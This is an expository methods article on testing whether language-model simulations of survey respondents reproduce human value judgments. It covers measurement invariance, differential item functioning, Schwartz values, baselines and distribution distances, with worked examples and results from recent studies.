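# Testing whether language model simulations of people preserve their value judgments

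## What is being tested and the ideas the test needs

A simulated respondent is a set of answers that a large language model gives when a researcher tells it to answer as a particular person or kind of person. The description in the prompt, called the persona, may be a short list (age, party, country) or a whole interview transcript. Researchers use simulated respondents mainly to save money and time. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports other reasons researchers give: a model can stand in for small or hard-to-reach groups, and it does not tire during a long questionnaire.

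Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 simulated Americans how much they value tradition, and their average answer is within a tenth of a point of the average in a real survey. This match doesn't show that the simulation preserved the values behind real people's answers, because 1,000 near copies of one moderate person could produce the same average as 1,000 people who differ as real people do.

Some common checks are not much stricter. Many studies test whether simulated respondents reproduce effects that earlier experiments found in people. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Cui and colleagues (2025) on 156 published studies, in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. Checking only the effects found in people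 would therefore make the simulations look more accurate than they were.

### Three uses

The most familiar use of these simulations is answering surveys. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about change at work, engagement and job performance. They gave 37 models profiles of employees from this sample and had each model answer the same questions. None of the questions measures values, but a values researcher would follow the same procedure.

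Researchers also use simulated people as annotators, who label texts as, for example, polite or offensive. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) told 23 open-weight models to judge texts as a person of a given gender, age, race or education, and compared the ratings with those of real annotators from the same group. Four men and four women rated one of the Reddit comments, which was about abortion laws. On a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive), both groups averaged 0.375. The men all chose one of two neighboring points near the middle, while two of the women chose 0, one chose the midpoint and one chose 1. Eight raters are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but their ratings show how an average can hide disagreement within a group.

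In the third use, simulated people deliberate. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 640 Korean personas, asked them about environmental and family policy, and then put them in groups of six to debate for three rounds. A policymaker might hope to use such a debate as a cheap preview of a citizens' assembly. For that to work, the simulated citizens must start with the public's opinions and change their minds for the kinds of reasons that persuade real participants.

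### Where the idea came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sample" in *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023). They used GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. For each real participant, they wrote a first-person backstory from the survey record, including race, age, ideology and churchgoing, and had the model complete a sentence about how that person had voted.

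The backstories solved a sampling problem. The people whose writing trained the model are not a fair cross-section of voters, so its unprompted answers would be skewed. If V is the vote and B the backstory, the survey supplies P(B), the true mix of backstories in the population, and the model supplies only P(V|B), the chance of a vote given a backstory. The method is therefore as good as the model's P(V|B), and no better. Argyle and colleagues gave the name algorithmic fidelity to the degree to which a model mirrors the relations among ideas, attitudes and social background in real groups. They set four criteria for it:

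- readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones;
- readers can infer the persona's main traits from the answers;
- the answers follow naturally from the persona;
- the answers show the same relations among ideas, demographics and behavior as human data.

They offered no numerical thresholds, only the advice to look for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

The simulated votes were close to the survey results on average. The model's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, against 0.404 in the survey. For Donald Trump, it was 0.432 against 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 against 0.412 in 2020. The correlation between individuals' simulated and reported votes was at least 0.90 in all three years, but among pure independents it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. A backstory that names a party is enough to predict most votes, so the model had to use other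 information to predict how independents voted, and it largely failed to do so.

A further study addressed the fourth criterion by giving the model eleven of a person's real survey answers and having it predict the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers was nearly the same as in the human data, but each pair combined a real answer with a simulated one. Filling in a whole questionnaire is harder because the model has to produce all the relations among the answers itself.

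Later results have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found good fidelity for some outcomes and distorted groups or cultures in others. The problem remains in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of generating samples with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human reference samples.

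### How researchers measure values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Votes and product ratings are not values in this sense. An attitude concerns a particular object, such as a tax or a candidate, and may reflect several values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists the theory's ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those close by), tradition, conformity and security.

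The ten values form a circle. Neighbors such as power and achievement share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict. One axis runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to concern for others (universalism, benevolence), and the other runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 countries, and simulated people should reproduce it. For example, real people who prize novelty tend to care less about custom, so simulated people should too.

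Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the ten values indirectly. Respondents read short portraits of other people and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait for self-direction describes someone who cares about having new ideas and likes to do things in an original way. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gave simulated people the 40-item version, while *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used a 57-item version that divides the circle into 19 values.

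Some people rate nearly everything as important and others stay near the middle of the scale, so Schwartz advises correcting for each respondent's average rating before comparing people. The correction doesn't change the spread of a person's ratings, because it assumes that the spread is real. That assumption is doubtful for simulated respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the standard deviation of a single respondent's answers in the Lithuanian data was 1.19 for people and 0.79 for simulated respondents. If the same happened on the PVQ, simulated people would seem to care about all ten values almost equally, even after the correction.

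Moral foundations theory starts from moral judgment instead of life goals. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the theory's current questionnaire, the MFQ-2, with data from 25 populations. It has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate on a five-point scale how well each statement describes them or their opinions. One proportionality statement is that people who work harder should end up with more money. The older questionnaire combined proportionality and equality in a single fairness foundation.

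The World Values Survey is broader and less tied to one theory. The European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*, lists seven rounds of national samples in over 90 countries since 1981, with a common questionnaire on subjects including religion, democracy, gender equality and well-being. An eighth round began in 2024. One well-known question, from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, asks respondents to pick their country's most important aims from a list: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) used the survey's data to test personas as brief as "Chinese, Buddhist".

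Schwartz objects that Inglehart's question measures values only indirectly. A person may choose free speech because they are tolerant, or because they belong to an intolerant fringe group and fear the government. More people also choose the item about prices when inflation is high. A model could learn which aim each kind of person usually picks without learning why they pick it, so a match on one such question is weak evidence about values.

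### The model's own answers

Researchers also give these questionnaires to models without assigning a persona. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used the PVQ this way and instructed models to report their own current leanings. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used separate prompts to ask for a typical human's answers and the model's own.

Results from prompts without a persona do not carry over to prompts with one. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol whether South Korea should prioritize adapting to climate change over shifting to renewable energy. The model chose adaptation 1% of the time with no persona and 97% of the time with full personas. Neither result was close to the 70% of real Koreans who chose it.

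A model's default judgments can still favor some groups. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models with no profile in the prompt came closest to the judgments of White, college-educated annotators. This finding describes models without a persona, so a separate test is needed to show whether adding one moves a model's judgments toward those of the group named in the prompt.

### Latent traits, loadings and intercepts

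An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire. No single item measures attachment to tradition well, so researchers use several. They treat the attachment as a latent trait, which is a quantity they cannot observe but can estimate from the pattern of answers.

Suppose the average person scores 0 on this trait, and one item describes someone who keeps their family's religious customs. Respondents rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6, with 6 the most similar. The intercept is the expected answer at a fixed reference level of the trait, here 0, and we set it to 3.5. The loading is how much the expected answer changes with each step up the trait, and we set it to 0.8. The expected answer is then 3.5 + 0.8 = 4.3 for a person one step above average and 3.5 − 1.6 = 1.9 for a person two steps below.

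If simulated respondents have the same traits but an intercept of 4.1, they answer this item 0.6 too high at every level of attachment. If they also answer a second tradition item 0.6 too low, the errors cancel and the average over both items matches the human average exactly, even though they answer each item differently from people with the same traits. A wrong loading is as easy to miss. With a loading of 0.1 instead of 0.8, a firm traditionalist at +2 and a firm skeptic at −2 would answer 3.7 and 3.3, where real people would answer 5.1 and 1.9, but the average is 3.5 in both cases.

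### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Measurement invariance means that items relate to the latent trait in the same way in two samples. Psychologists usually test it between countries or sexes; here the two samples are real people and simulated respondents. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) sets out the usual steps for that comparison. The items must group into the same traits (configural invariance), then have equal loadings (metric), equal intercepts (scalar) and equal leftover variation (strict, or residual).

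Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same idea at the level of a single item. An item has DIF when two people with the same level of the latent trait have different expected answers because they belong to different groups. The religious-customs item is an example, since the simulated answers to it are 0.6 too high at every level of attachment.

DIF is easy to confuse with a real difference in values. A tradition item has DIF by age only if old and young people who are equally attached to tradition answer it differently. If people over 70 rate the tradition items higher than people under 30, the older group may simply be more attached to tradition. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody observes this attachment directly. Researchers must estimate it from the same items that may have DIF, so many methods rely on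 anchor items, which the researcher assumes to be free of DIF.

If invariance holds, a difference in scores between simulated and real people reflects the trait and not the questions. The simulation can still be inaccurate, because a model might make conservative personas far more traditional than real conservatives while every item kept the same loading and intercept as in the human data.

Questionnaires can also fail among real people. Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries in which a short form of the first moral foundations questionnaire lacked the invariance needed to compare the countries. When a simulated sample fails on such a questionnaire, the researcher has to know how two human samples would have done before attributing the failure to the model.

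### What "preserve" can mean

A simulation can keep some features of human answers and lose others, so "the values were preserved" has at least five meanings.

Preserving value judgments can mean that the simulated and real averages match, for a whole population or for each group in it. This property is the easiest to check, and studies report it most often.

Preserving value judgments can also mean that simulated people within a group differ from each other as much as the real people do. When they differ less, the simulation has flattened the group. In the Korean study, two real people of the same sex, age band, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4 to 8% of the time. Jang and colleagues found that two GPT-6-sol personas with the same profile did so 46 to 47% of the time. Flattening can occur even when a model can describe the true spread. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned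 Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the same answer in all 200 repeated draws but correctly reported a 70–30 split when asked to describe the distribution.

A simulation may get the differences between groups backward, make them too small, or exaggerate them. When it exaggerates them, a person's party or religion predicts the simulated answers better than it predicts real ones, which is called over-determination. Flattening and over-determination are often hard to tell apart because both turn group members into types, but a simulation can make everyone in a group alike while also making the differences between groups too small.

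Invariance tests examine the relations among items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out that answers with correct averages but wrong relations still produce false positives when a researcher combines items into a scale. Their simulated employees showed statistically significant chains of influence, from one attitude through a second to a third, in four of seven cases where the real employees showed none.

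A simulation of deliberation must also reproduce how people's views change after they receive new information. In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after the panel received presentations and study materials. When Jang and colleagues gave short summaries of the arguments to agents built from real survey records, support fell in five of six models, by 28 percentage points in one. In two of those five, the fall brought support closer to the panel's 59.3%, so comparing only the second survey results would have counted a change in the wrong direction as an improvement.

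The number of these properties a researcher needs depends on the task. A researcher running a pilot study may need only the direction of a difference, while one calculating a sample size needs its magnitude and the spread of answers. Replacing the human sample requires every property of the joint distribution at once, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note.

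## Setting up a fair comparison between real and simulated people

### The intended use

Before collecting any simulated answers, a researcher should write down what the answers will be used for and which property of the answers that use depends on. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė went further and fixed their measures, comparisons and scoring weights before they queried a model, so they could not later choose the measures on which the models did best.

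| Intended use | What the simulation must keep |
|---|---|
| Pilot study | The direction of an effect |
| Calculating a sample size | The size of the effect and the spread of answers |
| Relating a value to attitudes or behavior | Equal loadings |
| Comparing the average importance of a value between groups | Equal loadings and equal intercepts |
| Auditing a questionnaire for group bias | A realistic change in answers when one trait in the persona changes |
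| Replacing a human sample | The whole joint distribution |

High accuracy does not guarantee any of these properties. Suppose simulated ratings of a tax are 0.2 too high for Republicans and 0.2 too low for Democrats. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the difference between the parties is off by 0.4. Hullman and colleagues give a general formula for the error in the coefficient of a one-variable regression, Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z), where Z is the variable (here party, coded 0 or 1) and ε is the simulated answer minus the real one. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression using them was off by roughly 30% and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues therefore accept unadjusted simulations for exploratory work, such as choosing which of several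 designs to try on people, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

### A questionnaire that works among people

The next choice is the questionnaire, which should already be invariant among the human groups under study.

The European Social Survey (ESS), run every two years since 2002, used a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire in its first eleven rounds. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, tested it on 39,596 people in 20 countries. The items did not distinguish all ten values the questionnaire is meant to measure, so they merged three pairs of neighbors (power with achievement, conformity with tradition, universalism with benevolence) and worked with seven. After they let four items load on a second value, the same grouping of items fitted all 20 countries. Requiring equal loadings across countries left the comparative fit index, on which 1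 is perfect, at 0.91. Requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.82, so they rejected that model. Researchers can therefore use the scale to study how values relate to attitudes in all 20 countries, but not to rank the countries by how much their people value security.

Smaller comparisons can still work. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let five items have different intercepts, kept the rest equal and got an acceptable fit. They could then report that security was 0.91 points more important in Spain on the six-point scale. *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) added the survey's second round and found equal loadings and intercepts between the two rounds within each of 19 countries. These tests compared countries and years, so a researcher who wants to compare parties or religions first has to run the same test on the human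 answers for those groups.

The merged values also matter for judging a model. GESIS, the social science institute that documents the scale, reports a correlation of 0.98 between the latent traits for power and achievement in German data from 2012. A simulated German sample that fails to separate the two therefore matches the real data in this respect.

The ESS replaced this scale in Round 12 (2025–26). *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which has 20 shorter, gender-neutral items. Its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, and the researchers postponed invariance tests until the data arrived. Stimulation, hedonism and tradition now have one item each, too few to estimate a separate latent trait for any of them. The old version is safer for an invariance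 test for now.

The value scales of the World Values Survey have a weaker record. Alemán and Woods argued in 2016 that they lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies (cited in Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*). In reply, Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, rejected invariance as the standard and argued for judging a scale by its links to things outside the questionnaire. Using emancipative values, a set of items about personal freedom and equality, they showed that such items may not correlate at all at the individual level even when the country averages are strongly linked to other features of those countries.

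Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added that loadings can differ between countries for arithmetic reasons, even if people in both countries understand the questions in the same way. If nearly everyone in one country gives the lowest possible rating to divorce, abortion and homosexuality, those ratings have almost no room to vary together, so the loadings differ from those in a country with ratings near the middle. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, called several of these arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect, including the claim that the items jointly make up a value, as prices make up a price index, and so need not reflect a common underlying trait. Welzel's side defended the arithmetic with a mathematical proof in *Against the Mainstream*, and Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in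 *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, continued the argument with items on sexual emancipation.

Welzel's defense of the scales rests on country averages, so it is little help to someone simulating individuals. If a scale's items do not correlate across real people, the simulation has no individual-level structure to reproduce. The arithmetic argument does apply to simulations, because simulated answers that crowd at one end of a scale can change the loadings. The researcher should therefore compare averages before attributing a failed test to how the model interprets the items. Factor models for ordered answer categories, which Lubke and Muthén recommended in 2004 for rating scales, are a sensible second check.

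### Matching respondents and splitting the samples

Each simulated respondent should represent one real respondent and have that person's traits. Both samples then contain the same mix of ages, regions and parties, so a difference between their answers cannot come from who is in the sample. The researcher can also compare each simulated answer with the real person's answer.

The persona must not contain the answers being tested. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) describes building each persona from a person's word-for-word answers to one questionnaire and having the model fill in a different questionnaire in a fresh context. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) instead divides the data by time, building personas from what people reported before a cutoff date and testing them on the same people's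 later answers. As a control, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) asks every question with and without the persona, which shows whether the persona improves the match with people's real answers.

A fair comparison also requires running the same test on real people's answers. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, split each of three US surveys in half at random and compared the halves. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in one half was 0.98 to 1.09 times the gap in the other. This range is the human ceiling, the result that real answers achieve. With ordinary demographic personas, the simulated gap was 1.39 to 2.23 times the human one, well above this range.

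For invariance, the comparison needs four samples: real and simulated respondents, each split by a group such as party. The persona has to state the group, or the model can only guess it. Suppose an item about obeying rules has these intercepts, all at the same level of attachment to conformity:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
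| Simulated | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Simulated minus real | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With four samples, real and simulated respondents from each party, a researcher can subtract the item's party bias among people (0.3) from its bias among simulated respondents (0.8) and see that the simulation added 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the simulated respondents would attribute the full 0.8 to the model. One who pooled the parties would find that the simulated intercept is 0.35 too high but miss that nearly all of the error falls on Republicans.

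Among real people in Denmark and Spain, five of the 21 items needed different intercepts. If simulated Danes and Spaniards differed on the same five items by the same amounts, the simulation would have reproduced a real difference in how the questionnaire works in the two countries, but a test without the human samples would count it as an error. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* came close to the four-sample design. It tested invariance between real and simulated answers, and also between men and women, where equal intercepts did not hold. To tell whether the questionnaire or the model caused this, a researcher needs to compare men and women separately in the real and simulated answers.

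### Fixing the prompt

Small changes in a prompt can change the model's answers, so the researcher should choose the prompt using one part of the human data and test it on another. Bang and colleagues chose all their settings using half of one survey, then changed only the topic names for the other two surveys.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine persona prompt formats on five open models. The prompts assigned the role through a direct instruction, a description of a third person, or a short interview in which the persona states its race and gender. They conveyed the group through a name such as Ms. Garcia, a plain description or a labeled field. The study then measured how far the simulated answers to 100 US opinion questions were from the real group's answers, on a measure where random answering scored 0.25. With a plain description, the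 best model scored 0.12 in the interview format and 0.14 with a direct instruction. Names made the models' descriptions of themselves less stereotyped but did not bring the best model's survey answers closer to people's.

*Question format and order.* The fairest default is the questionnaire that people saw, though switching to it may not reduce the error much. Jang and colleagues first gave their Korean personas a choice between two options, and the answers to seven questions differed from the public's by an average of 29 percentage points. The gap was 31 points with the original ranked-choice questions and 33 with the options in random order. On housing policy, 98.8% of personas put a dedicated supply of housing among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real respondents. The prompt format did not cause an error that large, which the researchers could learn only by trying several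 formats.

A model that answers the whole questionnaire in one call can make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. If each item gets its own call, the answers can be related only through the persona. The choice therefore affects the correlations that an invariance test examines. In Bang and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1-Sol answered everything in one call, and its answers to unrelated issues were 4.65 times as strongly correlated as real people's. For two open models, which gave separate probabilities for each item, the ratio stayed between 1.58 and 3.23. Because both the model and the procedure differed, these figures don't show how much the single call contributed. To isolate its effect, a researcher should run at least one model both ways.

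People answered in their own language, so the simulation should too. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same simulated respondents the questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English, the answers differed by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. A shift of that size could be mistaken for a difference in intercepts.

With many open models, researchers can read the probability of each answer option instead of drawing one answer. These probabilities describe how one simulated person's answers would vary over repeated runs, and are a poor substitute for the spread of opinion in a group. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option in 88% of cases. For a factor model, researchers should draw one answer per item for each simulated person.

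The plan also needs a rule for refusals. Wightman and colleagues asked ten commercial models, without personas, 47 questions about values and opinions from the ESS. The refusal rate ranged from 0.8% to 20.8%. They dropped eight questions that some models would not answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Dropping unanswered questions may therefore remove the value judgments that a researcher most wants to test.

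### Centering the Schwartz values

The correction Schwartz advises, within-person centering, subtracts a person's average rating over all items from their score on each value. Someone who averages 4.5 and scores 5.0 on tradition gets a centered score of 0.5, and so does someone who averages 3.5 and scores 4.0. GESIS recommends centered scores for comparing priorities between people or groups and raw ratings for factor analysis.

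The second recommendation is needed because a person's 21 centered ratings always add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other 20. The usual way of fitting a factor model requires the inverse of the items' covariance matrix, which doesn't exist after centering. Centering also creates correlations between unrelated items, which would be −1/20, or −0.05, for 21 items with equal variance. And it spreads errors from one item to the rest. If simulated respondents rate one item 2.1 points too high and the others correctly, their average rating rises by 0.1. After centering, that item is 2.0 points too high and the other 20 are each 0.1 too low.

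In a small simulation study, *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* (Rudnev, 2020) found that raw ratings gave biased results when people differed greatly in their overall rating level and the values were negatively related, as opposite values on Schwartz's circle should be. Centering increased bias when the values were positively related. Rudnev concluded that no general rule is possible. Borg and Bardi add that a person's average rating may reflect something meaningful, such as how they present themselves, rather than an error to remove.

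For a simulation test, it makes sense to fit the invariance models to raw ratings, compare priorities with centered scores, and report the average rating of each source separately. A language model that makes every simulated person rate all values half a point too high has distorted people's answers, and centering would hide the distortion.

### Repeated runs and sample size

Running a persona again produces another answer from the same simulated person. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and got the same answer every time on 15% to 77% of the questions, depending on the model. Counting repeated answers as new respondents makes an estimate look far more precise than it is.

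If a researcher runs n personas m times each, the effective number of respondents for estimating an average is about nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between personas rather than between runs of the same persona. With 50 personas, 20 runs each and ρ = 0.8, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 62 independent respondents would, and a standard error that assumes 1,000 respondents is about a quarter of the correct size. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how stable a simulated person's answers are. For the main analysis, the researcher should keep one run per persona or average each persona's runs first.

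Making the runs more random does not make them equivalent to different people either. Bang and colleagues tried common remedies for uniform answers, including longer backstories and a higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random). These weakened the excessive correlations between issues. But with these remedies in the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation between a simulated person's first and second answers was only 33 to 59% of the correlation for real people asked ten days apart. A simulated panel would show about twice as much opinion change as the real one.

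Even 10,000 personas share the errors of a single model, and adding more narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The size of the human sample also limits what a study can detect. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups' averages with 80% power at the usual 5% level, a study needs about 2 × (2.8/d)² people per group, or 174 for d = 0.3. The four-sample design compares two differences, so it needs twice as many, about 350 in each of the four cells, and nearly 800 for d = 0.2. Unlimited simulated respondents would at best halve the number of people needed. Close matching reduces that number further if the simulated answers track those of the individuals they represent, while tests on latent traits usually need more people because the trait is estimated. With their 263 employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could typically detect group differences of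 0.45 standard deviations or more, and 81% of their comparisons had too little power to detect a difference below 0.3. In a sample that small, finding no difference between the real and simulated groups is weak evidence that they match.

### Memorized surveys

A model may match a survey because its training data contained the questions and the published results. The match would then be little evidence of how the model would do on new questions. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. They recommend using models with documented training data or testing models on studies that took place after their training data end. A third option is to define a complete set of questions, pick some at random, and hold part of those back for the final test. The resulting accuracy estimate is valid only for the complete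 set, but it holds even if the model has memorized some of the questions.

A direct check is to ask the model to recite the questionnaire. In the Lithuanian study, models reproduced at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and recall was unrelated to how well a model simulated the employees. This check covers only the wording, since a model could have learned a survey's results without being able to recite its questions. Wightman and colleagues think models have probably seen both the questions and the results of the World Values Survey. They used the ESS instead, although its values scale has also been public for more than 20 years.

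Researchers can also use the new ESS scale to check for memorization. For example, it replaces the self-direction portrait about having new ideas with one about developing one's own opinions. They could give the same personas both versions and compare the answers to each with human answers to that version. A much closer match on the old items would suggest memorization but not prove it, since the items also differ in content. This check will become less useful over time because the new wording has been public since November 2025 and later models may have trained on it.

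## Checking accuracy, spread and group differences first

Once a researcher has matched real and simulated answers, they can run several checks that require only averages, variances and counts. These checks can expose a bad simulation before anyone fits a model with latent traits, and if an invariance test later fails, they help explain why.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, ran these checks on two surveys. They took ten questions on subjects such as abortion, gender roles and confidence in banks from the 2016 to 2024 rounds of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults. They also took 16 questions from the seventh round of the World Values Survey (WVS), with respondents from 63 countries. Some of the 16 ask for value judgments, such as how important God is in the respondent's life, but three ask only how common corruption is. Claude Haiku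 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models simulated about 100 respondents per question from personas with five to seven demographic facts. One prompt asked for a single answer and another for the probability of each answer.

### Individual accuracy against a lookup table

If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, anyone who always guesses that answer is right 80% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore needs a baseline. Chen and colleagues used a demographic lookup table, which predicts that a person will give the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half, so the table never used a person's own answer to predict it.

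For the GSS, they matched people on degree, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people matched, they matched on degree and race alone and, failing that, used the most common answer overall. For the WVS, they matched first on country, education and age group, then on country alone, and finally used everyone.

| Correct answers (%) | GSS, single answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answer | WVS, probabilities |
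|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 50.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Lookup table | 58.9 | 58.6–58.9 | 38.8 | 38.8–40.4 |

No model beat the table on the GSS, though Sonnet tied with it when asked for probabilities. A logistic regression on the same demographics did better than both, at 62.2%. On the WVS, the models' single answers were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The gap looks smaller when near misses get partial credit. Most WVS questions have ten-point scales, and the best model's guesses were off by 1.83 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table.

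A simulation that loses to the table can still be useful, because the table needs real answers to the same question and so can't predict answers to a new one. Exact-match accuracy also penalizes realistic variety. Suppose 60% of a group favors a law. The table predicts "favor" for everyone and is right 60% of the time. A simulation that reproduced this 60/40 split exactly would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time if nothing in the personas indicated who held which view.

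Scoring the probabilities avoids this problem. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to the person's real answer, averaged over people. No forecast based on the same facts has a lower expected log-loss than the true probabilities. All four models still did worse than the table, so the variety in their answers does not fully explain the shortfall. The two Claude models came close on the GSS (0.84 against 0.81).

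A simpler baseline ignores demographics and predicts that everyone will give the average human answer to each question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that it beat language models in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point accuracy scales. Of the 52 empirical papers they reviewed, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline. Without it, a model that has learned only which questions get higher answers from nearly everyone can look good, because its predictions will correlate highly with real answers across questions.

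Ahn and colleagues removed this advantage by subtracting each item's average from both the real and the predicted answers. The predictions then explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in how people deviated from the average. In the one dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61.2% of that variance was stable, so random answering is not the main reason for the low figures. Most of the items did not measure values. The model did much better on ten questions about support for policies, where its predictions of how a person would react to a particular item accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance, compared with only 0.4 points on 29 other questions.

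A short persona may also hold too little information for any method to succeed. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) returned to their Lithuanian workplace questionnaire with 14 models that output a probability for each point of a scale. All 14 predicted individual answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other respondents did. But a regression trained on real answers and the same profile fields improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. Running such a regression first gives a rough idea of how much a persona can contribute. The study also used stricter baselines, a human ceiling and a copula that reproduces the correlations between items, which matter when comparing whole questionnaires.

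### Distance between answer distributions

A researcher who needs a realistic population rather than correct guesses about individuals can compare the shares of real and simulated people who choose each answer. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares. It equals the share of simulated people who would have to change their answer for the two sets of shares to match, but it ignores how far those answers would have to move. If 10% of simulated respondents choose 6 instead of 5 on a six-point scale, the distance is 0.10, and it is also 0.10 if they choose 1 instead of 5. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, multiplies the share by the number of steps, so it is 0.10 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. This usually makes it the better choice for rating scales.

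Chen and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. When the models gave single answers, the divergence ranged from 0.06 to 0.09 on the GSS and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the WVS. Asking them for probabilities instead lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.02 on the GSS, and to about 0.04 or 0.05 on the WVS for every model except the small Llama. The same models that guessed individuals' answers poorly could therefore describe the population fairly well.

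With the probability prompt, the researchers could not read 85% of the small Llama's WVS responses, 57% of its GSS responses, or 40% of Haiku's WVS responses. The accuracy figures above exclude unreadable responses. Counting them as wrong lowers the small Llama's accuracy with this prompt from 51% to 22% on the GSS and from 18% to 3% on the WVS.

### Variance within groups

The variance of an answer Y has two parts, where X stands for the facts in the persona:

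Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

Total variance is the variance between the averages of different kinds of people plus the average variance among people of the same kind. To minimize squared error on individuals, a method should predict the average for each person's kind, which removes all variance among people of the same kind. A simulation that predicts individuals well can therefore show much less variation than the real population.

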